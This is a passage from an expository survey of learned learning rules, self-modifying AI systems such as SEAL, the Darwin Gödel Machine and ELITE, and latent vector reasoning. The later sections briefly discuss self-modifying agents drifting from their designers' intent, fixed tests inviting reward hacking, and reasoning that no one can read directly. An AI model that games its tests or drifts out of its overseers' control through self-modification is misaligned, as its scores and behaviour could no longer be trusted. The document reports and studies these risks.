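The right-hand side is a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted by how its input compares with the new one. A simplified form of attention computes the same sum. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.2, gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so it predicts 6 for an input of 3. The attention sum is 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4), which is also 6. One layer can therefore reproduce a step of gradient descent while its own weights stay the same.

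This shows what a transformer could do, but a chatbot may do something else. Standard attention rescales its weights to add up to 1, a step the simplified form leaves out. The sum above also does not depend on the order of the examples. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi found that real language models and gradient descent differ in their sensitivity to that order. They regard the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis.

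The answers alone reveal little about how the model found them. Fitting the best straight line through the examples would also give 6, and so would recognising the two times table, which the model has seen many times. In that last case, the prompt would only have triggered an existing skill. An invented rule is a better test of learning, but several procedures could still produce the same answers, as with the networks that added numbers on a dial.

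### Learning which computation to do next

A network can also apply this kind of learning to the results of its own thinking. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to decide what to think about before acting. In one task, the network chose between two or three snacks. At each step it could either commit to a snack or take a small penalty to get a noisy estimate of one snack's value. Training rewarded good final choices and subtracted the penalties for the estimates. The researchers then froze the weights and compared the network with people, using eye movements as a sign of which snack a person was considering.

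The network learned to examine the snacks it had examined less, whose values it had therefore estimated less precisely. With three snacks, it soon stopped examining the worst one. People did the same. Simple readouts of the hidden state recovered the network's estimate of each snack's value, and the precision of that estimate, almost perfectly. The network learned to track these quantities without being instructed to, and a mathematically optimal chooser tracks them too.

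In a harder task, people and the network had to choose a route through a branching graph of rewards. People had 15 seconds and could see the reward only at the point they were looking at. Both people and the network concentrated on points near the start and tended to extend paths where they had already found high rewards. People returned from a point to the one before it more often than chance, but the network did not.

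The network also treated good and bad rewards differently in its internal calculations. A good reward at a point made the network more inclined to move to that point and to the one leading to it. A bad reward made it less inclined to move to that point, but didn't affect its inclination to move to the earlier one in the same way, even when the other way on from there was also bad. A standard planning calculation would have given the earlier point a lower value in that case. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that this asymmetry hardly affected the network's choices. Someone who watched only its moves would have missed the asymmetry, which might matter more in a graph with other rewards.

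Part of the resemblance to people comes from the design. The researchers wrote the component that returns the estimates and fixed which computations it could perform. The network learned when to use these computations and what to apply them to. In the graph task, the researchers made the network finish planning before it moved, and stopped it from examining a point before the one that led to it, so it had to plan forwards. They also adjusted a training setting to roughly match the amount of noise in human behaviour.

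### A rule that one agent can pass to another

In the bandit network, the learner and its learning rule are the same set of weights, so the rule can't be transferred to a different agent. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) separates the learning rule from the learner. Its rule, the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a network whose outputs are used to update other networks.

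An agent trained with LPG produces its policy and 30 numbers to which the designers gave no meaning. LPG reads a short stretch of the agent's experience backwards. For each step, it receives the reward, the probability the agent gave to the action it took, and the 30 numbers before and after the step. It then outputs how strongly to encourage or discourage each action, and what the 30 numbers should have been. The agent adjusts its weights accordingly. LPG never receives the agent's observations or the identity of its actions, so the same rule works in games that look nothing alike.

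The outer loop has a hard problem because the 30 numbers can't help the agent until LPG uses them, and using them doesn't help until they contain something useful. Human-designed methods avoid this by fixing the meaning in advance. They train a *value function*, an estimate of future reward, usually by *bootstrapping*, which means using the next estimate to correct the current one. For example, if a move earns 1 point and leads to a position worth about 5, the current position is worth about 6.

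LPG similarly learned a richer version of a concept people had already devised, the value function. When the researchers trained a small network to predict ordinary values from the 30 numbers, it did almost as well as when it used a conventional value function. It could also recover values for agents that give less weight to distant rewards, which can't be done from a single conventional value. Different random starting numbers converged to almost the same result, though no theory guarantees this.

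Junhyuk Oh, Matteo Hessel and colleagues discovered LPG entirely on toy tasks, mostly small grids with objects to collect. Agents trained with it still beat human scores on 14 Atari video games. Overall, LPG did worse than A2C, a standard hand-designed method, and its outer loop was unstable without several penalties that people had added, such as one against very large updates.

### DiscoRL

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, developed the idea on a much larger scale. Silver, who forecast that machines would find more efficient mechanisms of thought, is a co-author. The system, DiscoRL, contains a *meta-network* that sets the training targets for an agent's policy and for predictions that have no preset meaning. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the targets it sets are random at first.

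Many agents then play a variety of games, each in its own copy of a game, and all use the shared meta-network to update themselves. The outer loop measures how well they play after the updates and calculates how each weight of the meta-network should have differed for them to play better. In DiscoRL this calculation passes back through 20 updates, rather than the single update in the one-number example.

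Twenty updates are a small part of an agent's training. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that DiscoRL's agents trained for 20 million to 200 million steps before new ones replaced them. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that cutting such a calculation short biases it. An effect that appears only after hundreds of updates, such as a habit that slowly makes the agent stop exploring, can go uncorrected.

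Disco57, the rule discovered on 57 Atari games, scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. The score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. The agents were new, but the rule had been developed on the same games, so the score is evidence of how good a rule the outer loop can find but only weak evidence that the rule works elsewhere.

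Oh, Kemaev and colleagues tested Disco57 on two benchmarks that had not been used to discover it: ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets to the training games and discovered a second rule, Disco103. They tested the two rules on Sokoban, the dungeon game NetHack and the survival game Crafter, none of which had been used to discover either rule. Across these benchmarks, the discovered rules beat the best existing methods or were competitive with them. The rules also worked for agents much larger than those used in discovery.

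The researchers discovered better rules when they used more games, and more varied and complex ones. A rule they discovered only on toy tasks did poorly on Atari. DiscoRL's designers still had to assemble a good collection of problems, even though they did not have to work out a better update formula themselves.

Some of DiscoRL's predictions carry information that a conventional value function leaves out, about large rewards coming fairly soon and about how uncertain the agent's policy will be in the near future. People can understand both ideas once they are found, although neither was part of the design. But these ideas describe only part of what the predictions contain, and knowing them is not enough to write down the learning rule.

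People still specified much of the learning process. They kept a conventional value function alongside the open-ended predictions, and chose the structure of the meta-network, the form of the agent's outputs, the reward that the outer loop maximises and the method it uses to do so. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) gives a small example from repeated games against an opponent. The researchers run the learned rule a second time with the names of the two actions swapped and average the results, because the names should not matter.

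### How the discovered rules do in new settings

Gaspard tested Disco103 in conditions far from those in which it was discovered. His agents were small networks that received short lists of numbers instead of images, and they trained for only 4 million steps. He compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015, and with GREMLIN, a rule he had discovered himself. The scores are averages over five agents, and higher is better.

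| Task | Disco103 | DQN | GREMLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 | 47 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 | 178 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 | 189 |

Disco103 beat the older method, DQN, on two of six tasks, and on Seaquest the difference was small compared with the spread between agents. The comparison somewhat favours DQN, because its agents always took the action they rated highest, while the others chose partly at random. This is also a single small study, but it suggests that a rule with record scores in one setting can do worse than a decade-old formula in another.

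In GREMLIN, Gaspard tried to do without human-designed games by generating games from random neural networks. He discovered the rule on 16 of them. The rule did better than its untrained version in all 26 games he tested, including the six in the table. On its training games, it closed roughly 90% or more of the gap between random play and DQN, but DQN still did better on every one. Gaspard still shaped the generated games, because half of each reward came from following a built-in strategy and he kept only games that a standard method could learn. This fits Brooks's point that human effort moves elsewhere.

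Training alongside other learners is a different kind of unfamiliar setting. DiscoRL's agents trained alone, in games with fixed rules. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) paired a Disco103 agent with a partner that was learning at the same time. In a short navigation experiment, the pair's joint reward rose by 1.07. But when the trained agent played with the original version of its partner, the pair scored 0.12 less than before any training. The agent itself had become slightly worse, and its partner's learning had masked the decline.

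When Luo and Li trained for eight times as long, Disco103 overtook a hand-designed method that had been ahead in the short runs. They present their results as general laws, but a preprint covering a few simulated tasks cannot establish that. Whether or not they are right, freezing a discovered rule fixes only the rule's weights, while the agent's policy, its stored experience and the rule's internal state all continue to change. Testing Disco103 as a rule therefore does not test every agent that will learn from it, which matters more when systems keep learning after release.

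### Which methods give readable rules

Gradient descent can be written in one line, but LPG is a network with about 200,000 parameters. Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of obtaining a learned rule and gave their own ratings of how easy the results were to understand. They rated rules stored in neural networks as bad. They gave a medium rating to equations that a program had fitted to such a network's outputs, because the equations tended to contain many unexplained constants. They gave the best rating to rules that a language model had proposed as code, because each came with a plain-text explanation from the model.

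The readable methods worked in fewer cases. Goldie and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite the part of a standard method, PPO, that limits how far one update can change a policy. Its versions did worse than the neural network on the training tasks but best on new ones. They also closely resembled the PPO formula the model started from. With a more complicated rule, whose inputs included how long training had run and whether neurons had gone inactive, most attempts to get a readable rule failed. The fitted equations were almost constant, and many of the language model's proposals caused errors. In a related test, the model started from Adam, a better hand-designed optimiser, and succeeded with a rule very similar to it.

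The researchers tried neither readable method on LPG. Fitting an equation would have meant handling 19 inputs over about 20 steps, or some 380 variables. The language model needed an existing formula to improve, and the researchers knew of no suitable one for predictions whose meaning is not set in advance. They also ran each discovery only once. Newer language models may handle many inputs better than o3-mini did. But the readable rules in this study were easy to follow partly because they stayed close to formulas that people already understood, and a better model would not remove that limitation.

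## Systems that change their memory, weights or code while in use

A system can keep changing after its designers finish training it. Learning from a prompt is the mildest case, and its effects end with the conversation. Other systems store notes, adjust their weights or rewrite the program around the model. A deeper change can affect more of the system's later behaviour, but it is not always harder to read. For example, a programmer can read a rewritten program more easily than a changed weight, which is an unlabelled number.

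### Notes that an agent keeps

An agent can write notes to a file during one task and read them back into its prompt during a later one. Its weights don't change, and deleting the file removes the effect. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that built such a memory without being told to. One of its tasks was to improve a program that predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper.

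The agent recorded that version 55 of the program had the best accuracy, 63%, but was "too harsh" because it accepted only 25% of papers. Version 64 had 61% accuracy and accepted 53%. The agent noted that it should combine version 55's critical reasoning with version 64's balance. By version 66, accuracy had fallen to 52% and the program accepted 94% of papers. The agent blamed an over-correction in the previous version, wrote stricter criteria for rejection, and set itself a target of 62% to 64%.

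People can follow this reasoning easily, but a note can also preserve a mistake. The experiment's full training test had only 100 papers, so chance shifts an accuracy of about 62% by roughly five points either way, and version 55 may have been no more accurate than version 64. The agent did not account for this, and every later version that read the note inherited the ranking. The swing in how many papers the program accepted, however, is too large to be explained by chance.

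### Extra training on the task at hand

*Test-time training* adjusts a model's weights for the task it is about to attempt, usually only for that task. Researchers have used it heavily on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after an unstated change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid.

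A few pairs of grids are too little to train on, so a program makes more by rotating, reflecting or resizing both grids in a pair in the same way. It then trains the model briefly on the enlarged set, often adjusting only a *low-rank adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen ones. After the model answers the puzzle, the program discards the adapter. Each puzzle triggers the training, and people set the whole procedure in advance, including the step that undoes the change.

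Akyürek, Damani and colleagues showed in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) that a model can do better by training on the examples in its prompt than by only reading them. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) separates the effect of training from that of a simpler method. The model solves several rotated or reflected copies of a puzzle, a program reverses those changes in the answers, and the most common answer is chosen. This method raised accuracy on ARC's private puzzles 2.6-fold without changing any weights. Training on each puzzle brought a further threefold increase.

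The contest organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), describes the effect of a few minutes of test-time training as "shallow recombination" of abilities the model already has. The report also predicted that such training would become the main way for language models to improve on tasks unlike those they were originally trained on.

The prediction has held up poorly for the largest models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that this general-purpose model scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC. Companies normally serve the same frozen weights to every user, so the model probably wasn't trained on each puzzle during the test. Some specialised systems still use that method. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) compares two of them, VARC and TRM, and finds that the amount of training before and during the test affects their results.

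### Models that write their own training data

In test-time training, people choose how to transform the examples and how long to train. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gave some of those choices to the model. In its system, SEAL, the model writes a *self-edit* containing text to train on and, for some tasks, settings such as the step size. A fixed program then uses the self-edit to train the model.

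One experiment tested whether SEAL could absorb facts. The model received a short passage and wrote a list of its implications. The program trained an adapter on the passage and the list, and the adapted model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop used rejection fine-tuning. It sampled five of these lists, called self-edits, for each passage and trained the model to write more like the best one. Zweiger and colleagues had tried GRPO, but training was unstable.

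After two rounds with 50 passages each, they tested a model with about 7 billion parameters on new passages, either one at a time or 200 together:

| Text used for training | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's implications, before SEAL's training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
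| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. Training the model on its own restatements of the passage added several points even before reinforcement learning, which then added 7.3 points for single passages but only 2.8 for the set of 200. SEAL learned to prepare material, in ordinary English, in a form that suits gradient descent. Its reward depended only on whether the answers improved, so nothing checked whether the implications it wrote were true.

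In a second experiment, on ARC puzzles, SEAL chose the transformations and training settings from a menu that people had written. Its choices led to the right answer in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning and 0% when the model only read the examples. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that a small model could solve with the best hand-chosen settings, which therefore scored 100%.

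SEAL's changes to a model's weights are meant to last. Removing the adapter or restoring a saved copy of the weights can undo a change, but a single change is hard to remove once later ones have built on it. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

The method is also slow, because scoring one self-edit means training and testing a model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. Each passage needs a ready-made set of questions, which most documents lack. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but it keeps SEAL's restriction that the model supplies data and settings and a fixed method applies them.

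### Forgetting, and memory that learns at several speeds

The decline in SEAL's earlier knowledge is an example of *catastrophic forgetting*. A memory with a single weight w, which returns w × key for any key, shows the cause. To store the value 4 under the key 1, training sets w to 4. To then store the value 2 under the key 2, training sets w to 1. The key 2 now correctly returns 2, but the key 1 returns 1 instead of 4. Both facts depend on the same weight, and the second update used only the second fact. A large network has far more weights, but its facts still share them.

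One way to protect old knowledge is to let some weights change quickly and others slowly. Titans, a 2025 design from Google researchers, contains a memory network that keeps training while the model reads. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea. It compares current language models to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. In a transformer, attention responds to each new token, while the layers that hold most long-term knowledge stop changing when training ends. *Nested Learning* treats these as the two ends of a scale and adds layers that update at speeds in between.

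In the Hope model, the fast parts adapt at once but soon lose what they stored, while the slow parts keep it for longer. When one part loses knowledge, the model can therefore partly recover it from another. Hope also includes a version of Titans that learns its own update rule. The agents in the previous section did this too, but in Hope the rule modifies the model that contains it.

Any text that Hope reads can change its weights. Its learned rule determines which changes to keep as it reads, without a separate test, and the only sure way to undo a change is to restore a saved copy. Behrouz and colleagues describe Hope as a proof of concept and report promising results on learning new languages, answering questions about new documents and handling long texts. Hope can manage forgetting but not eliminate it, because its memory compresses what it reads into a limited number of weights.

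### A machine that waits for a proof

Except for the agent that added a memory to itself, the systems above do not change their own programs. In *Goedel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who had worked on self-improving programs since the 1980s, proposed a machine that could rewrite any part of its software. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel.

The machine starts with a program for solving problems, a *utility function* that scores how well things go, and a formal description of itself. One part of it searches for proofs. As *Can Machines Design?* (2018) explains, the search is for a *target theorem*, which states that

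utility after making this rewrite > utility of the machine as it is

When the machine proves this for some rewrite, it schedules the change.

The same condition protects the utility function. Schmidhuber considers the objection that the machine might replace its utility function with a bogus one that promises enormous rewards. It could do so only after proving that the replacement is useful according to the present function. A machine whose utility function rewards chess wins, for example, would not win more games by counting its losses as wins. The drawback of the condition is that the machine ignores any improvement whose value it cannot prove, however good.

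Nobody has made it practical to prove in advance that a change will improve a modern AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a tool that runs tests for a coding agent. The tool may confuse an agent whose language model learned to work with a different tool, even though it seems bound to help. A proof that it will help would require a formal account of how that language model will behave, and no such account exists.

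### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests its changes instead of proving that they help. It begins with one coding agent, made of a frozen language model and a *scaffold*, the Python program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The DGM rewrites only the scaffold, which at first had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

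The DGM starts each cycle by picking a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A version's chance of being picked rises with its test score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. As a simplified example, suppose this chance is proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of offspring. A version that solves 40% of its tasks and has three offspring would get a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has none would get 0.30, so the DGM would be three times as likely to pick this weaker but less explored version.

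The parent then reads the logs of its own test and proposes one new feature. For example, if it damaged several files because its editor could only replace whole files, it might propose an editor that replaces a chosen piece of text. The parent receives this proposal as a normal programming task and implements it in its own code, which produces a child.

The child first attempts 10 tasks, which test whether it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. In the experiments on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, a child that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and was one of the two best so far went on to 200.

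A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score affects how often the DGM builds on it. The best agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions that had scored worse than their parents. The archive also makes changes easy to reverse, because it keeps every earlier version that still works.

### What the scores measure

After 80 cycles over about two weeks, the agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Runs that kept the modifying agent fixed, or that kept only the latest version, did worse.

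The DGM found features without being told which to add. They included editing by line or by piece of text, making several attempts at a task, and using a language model to choose the best attempt. Human programmers use all of these in their own agents, so they are not a new way of thinking.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The Decoder described the findings in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

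These faults make it hard to treat the 50% as a measure of skill. They affect the comparison with 20% less, because the same frozen model worked on the same kind of tasks before and after. But a better scaffold could have helped the model use solutions it had memorised. Other tests support a real gain. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, reaching 24.5%. With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

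The Polyglot results also show how a system can improve its score more than its skill. During the search, the DGM measured its agents on 50 of the benchmark's 225 tasks, and the best agent solved 38.0% of those 50. If the results on those 50 held, the agent solved about 29% of the other 175, roughly double the original agent's 14%. The search score overstated the improvement, which can happen without any cheating because a search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one.

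Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, guarded against this by scoring the chosen agent only on tasks not used in the search. They tested the selection method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM. Over 12 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method raised the Polyglot score from 57.4% to 64.0%. The best of 96 edits made before the main search, all within two steps of the original scaffold, reached 60.6%, so about half the gain was available without a long chain of self-improvement.

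### Successors in 2026

Later systems each replace some part of the DGM that was fixed or expensive. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how a parent is chosen, judging a version by the results of its descendants as well as its own. For each version it draws a random number from a distribution with mean

(1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

and develops the version with the highest draw. A version with 30 successes and 30 failures and a version with no results both have a mean of 0.5, but the draws for the second vary far more, so it gets its chance. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes a proof that, under certain assumptions, knowing a version's true potential in this sense would be enough to imitate the Gödel machine. A real system has only an estimate.

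The *Mendel Gödel Machine* shares information between separate lines of descent. Darzi and colleagues quote scores of 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. The system used a newer language model than the DGM, so the difference between the two systems' scores does not measure the value of sharing.

*Hyperagents* lets the agent also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which people had written for the DGM. The new system's score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, but the ability to rewrite this procedure made little difference there. It helped more outside programming. On the task of predicting whether conferences accepted papers, the DGM's median score over five runs stayed at 0, while the new system reached 71%. The starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. A version of the DGM that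 people had adapted to the task reached 59%, and its gap with the new system could be due to chance.

A transfer test gives better evidence that the agent had become better at making improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used the procedure evolved in the experiments on papers and robots to develop a grader for olympiad mathematics, a task it had never worked on. In 50 steps its best grader reached 63%, while the original procedure made no progress. But when both procedures had 200 steps and could keep modifying themselves, they finished at 64% and 61%, too close to tell apart. The evolved procedure sped up early progress, but the experiment did not establish that the gains keep compounding, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

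Ren, Rong, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) removed test scores from the self-improvement loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. Their system, ELITE, reads its own code, proposes several improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent program. It then compares the resulting programs, works out which features are compatible, and writes a single descendant that combines them. Automatic checks confirm that the descendant runs and can use its tools, but not that it is better at programming.

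On 60 tasks from a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, ELITE rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The DGM reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, which is only one or two more tasks than ELITE solved. ELITE got almost the same result without feedback on which of its changes had worked. This suggests that, in this setting, most of the improvement came from knowledge about building coding agents that was already in the language model, and little came from trial and error.

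All these systems change between rounds of testing, before anyone uses the finished agent, whereas Live-SWE-Agent changes in the middle of a job. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as the first software agent to develop its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while it works.

### Fixed rules and changing knowledge

*Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning*, by the Temple University computer scientist Pei Wang, describes his system NARS, whose rules of inference never change. NARS "programs itself" only in the sense that its knowledge, and therefore its behaviour, depends on its experience. Wang accepts that a system could rewrite its source code, but thinks this is often not the most reliable or efficient way to adapt.

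Each belief in NARS has two numbers. Its *frequency* is the share of the evidence that supports it. Its *confidence* is the amount of evidence so far divided by that amount plus a constant, which represents evidence still to come. If the constant is 1 and a lamp came on in three of four presses of a switch, the belief that the switch turns on the lamp has a frequency of 3/4 = 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5 = 0.8. After five more presses that all fail, the frequency falls to 3/9, or about 0.33, and the confidence rises to 9/10 = 0.9. Confidence never reaches 1, so the system can revise any belief, including those its designer put in.

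NARS produces new behaviour by combining beliefs. If it also believes that a lit lamp makes a page readable, it can deduce that pressing the switch makes the page readable. If its goal is to read the page, it then derives the goal of pressing the switch. The designer or a tutor supplies the first goals and their importance, and the system derives the rest. Derived goals can conflict, and NARS weighs them against each other as its beliefs change.

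NARS's response to a problem depends on what it has experienced, which beliefs it happens to recall and how much time it has, so a person could justify every step it takes and still be unable to predict the next one. Wang accepts that such a system loses the "predictability and repeatability" of ordinary programs, which he considers unavoidable for any system that has to adapt with too little knowledge and time. His account shows that fixed rules are not enough to make behaviour predictable, but it does not show how well the design works because he reports no test scores.

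### Drift, and the parts that stay fixed

A system can change in small steps until it behaves in a way that nobody chose, a process known as *drift*. The paper-reviewing program went from rejecting most papers to accepting almost all of them within a dozen versions, although each change was meant as a correction. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the DGM's archive, one bad modification made all later ones harder, because the damaged agent had to do the repairs. When Ren and colleagues stopped checking that ELITE's programs ran properly, its performance collapsed.

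A system scored only on programming could lose qualities that no test measures, such as caution with other people's files. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make such a loss worse over generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which they ran in isolation from other systems.

What limits these systems is the part they cannot change:

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
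|---|---|---|
| Test-time training on ARC | An adapter, for one puzzle | The original weights and the training procedure |
| SEAL | Its weights | The update method, the test questions and the reward |
| Hope | Its memory weights, by a rule it has learned | The architecture |
| Gödel machine | Any of its software, given a proof | Nothing, in principle |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | The language model, the benchmark, the choice of parents and the method of proposing changes |
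| Hyperagents | Its scaffold and its method of proposing changes | The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| ELITE | Its scaffold | The language model and the validity checks |
| NARS | Its beliefs, concepts and derived goals | The rules of inference |

None of the coding agents in the table retrains the language model that does most of its thinking. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left retraining for future work because of the cost.

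Researchers are already moving other items out of the last column. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report early experiments in which the agent also modifies how parents are chosen. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, because it argues that a fixed test invites reward hacking and stops being informative once agents score near the top. A new evaluator takes over only after passing a check against known correct answers, and the evaluators have no influence on that check.

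## Reasoning in internal vectors instead of words

A standard transformer runs each of its layers once to produce a token, so its fixed number of layers limits how many steps of calculation it can do before it writes something down. To solve problems that need more steps, models write out their working and read it back. Researchers are now building models that carry more of the calculation forward as *vectors*, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. This is called *latent reasoning*, and no one can read it directly.

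### Counting steps with and without writing

Suppose a prompt lists numbered boxes, each containing the number of the next box to open, and asks which box you reach after 12 steps. Each step depends on the result of the one before. If a network has four layers and each layer can follow one step, the network completes only four steps in one pass through its layers. If it has to answer then, it can only guess.

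When the network writes out its working, it writes down the number it has reached by the end of the first pass. That number becomes part of the input for the second pass, which reaches step eight, and a third pass reaches step 12. The network can also reach step 12 in three passes without writing anything down, by sending the output of its last layer straight back to its first.

| Design | Layers | Passes | Steps in sequence | Numbers written before the answer |
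|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Written working | 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Loop | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Deeper network | 12 | 1 | 12 | 0 |

Real networks can sometimes merge steps, as the model in the letter puzzle did with its shortcuts. But some trails will still be too long for any network with a fixed number of layers.

### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

A written token carries very little of what the network has calculated. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 65,536 conveys at most 16 bits, while the vector behind that choice may contain thousands of numbers. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that keeps the whole vector, called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought".

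A model normally turns its final vector, h, into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and looks up the input vector that represents it. Coconut skips these steps during the reasoning phase:

written working: next input = vector for the chosen token

Coconut: next input = h

The model learned to do this in stages, starting with complete written solutions. The researchers then replaced the first written step with one or two vectors, then the first two steps, and so on. The loss covered only the remaining text, so the vectors had to help the model predict that text but did not have to encode the missing words. This left the model free to represent the steps in its own way.

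Hao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small, old language model. Their tests included GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver has to find a path through many statements about invented categories.

| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written working | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's staged training, with blank "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
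| Coconut without the staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On the mathematics problems, Coconut was less accurate than written reasoning but generated about a third as many tokens. A version with blank tokens in place of the vectors scored ten points lower than Coconut, so the vectors contributed something. On ProsQA, the blank tokens did almost as well as the vectors, so the large gain over written reasoning came mainly from the staged training.

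This also weakens the paper's most striking claim, that Coconut searches several paths at once. Hao and colleagues interrupted the model after one or two vectors, made it continue in words, and measured how likely it was to name each category. In one puzzle, the leading category after one vector had a probability of only 0.33, but after two vectors a category on a different branch had a probability of 0.87. They compare this to a *breadth-first search*, which keeps several options open before choosing. The model may well work this way, but it did not need to pass vectors along for its high score.

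Without the staged training, Coconut did no better than a model that answered immediately. It learned to reason in vectors only when its training started with reasoning in words, so it falls short of the self-discovered thinking that Silver and Sutton expect.

### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a loop into a model from the start of its training. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers read the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers turn the result into a prediction. The block follows the rule

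h(t+1) = f(h(t), input)

where h(t) is the internal state after t passes and f is the block, which uses the same weights each time. The state starts as random numbers. The input goes in again on every pass because a calculation that improves its answer step by step needs the question as well as its latest attempt. When gradient descent moved a value towards a target of 4, for example, every step used the target.

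With r passes through the block, a token goes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, which is 8 layers for one pass and 132 for 32. Unlike Coconut, Huginn loops before each token and then writes the token as usual, so it can combine looping with written reasoning.

The researchers varied the number of passes through the loop during training, with an average of about 32. Their first two attempts failed, showing that a network may never learn to use a loop its designer supplies. In the first, the model's internal state became the same for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, so 32 passes predicted text no better than one.

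In the successful run, Huginn solved none of the GSM8k problems with a single pass. With 32 passes it solved 34.8%, or 42.1% under more lenient rules on answer format. It also wrote out its working in this test, so the loops added to the written reasoning rather than replacing it. The useful number of passes depended on the task. When Huginn had to choose the most plausible ending to a passage, eight passes gave nearly the full benefit. On a set of school science questions, the gains stopped after 8 to 12 passes with no examples in the prompt, but continued to about 32 passes with 25 or more examples.

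Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that ran the block only once. At the same early point in training, the looped model scored 9.0% on GSM8k and the single-pass version scored 1.8%. But the looped model did far more computation per token, so the comparison does not show that looping works better than using the same amount of computation on extra layers. OLMo-2, an ordinary transformer with twice as many parameters and five times as much training text, scored 61.9%.

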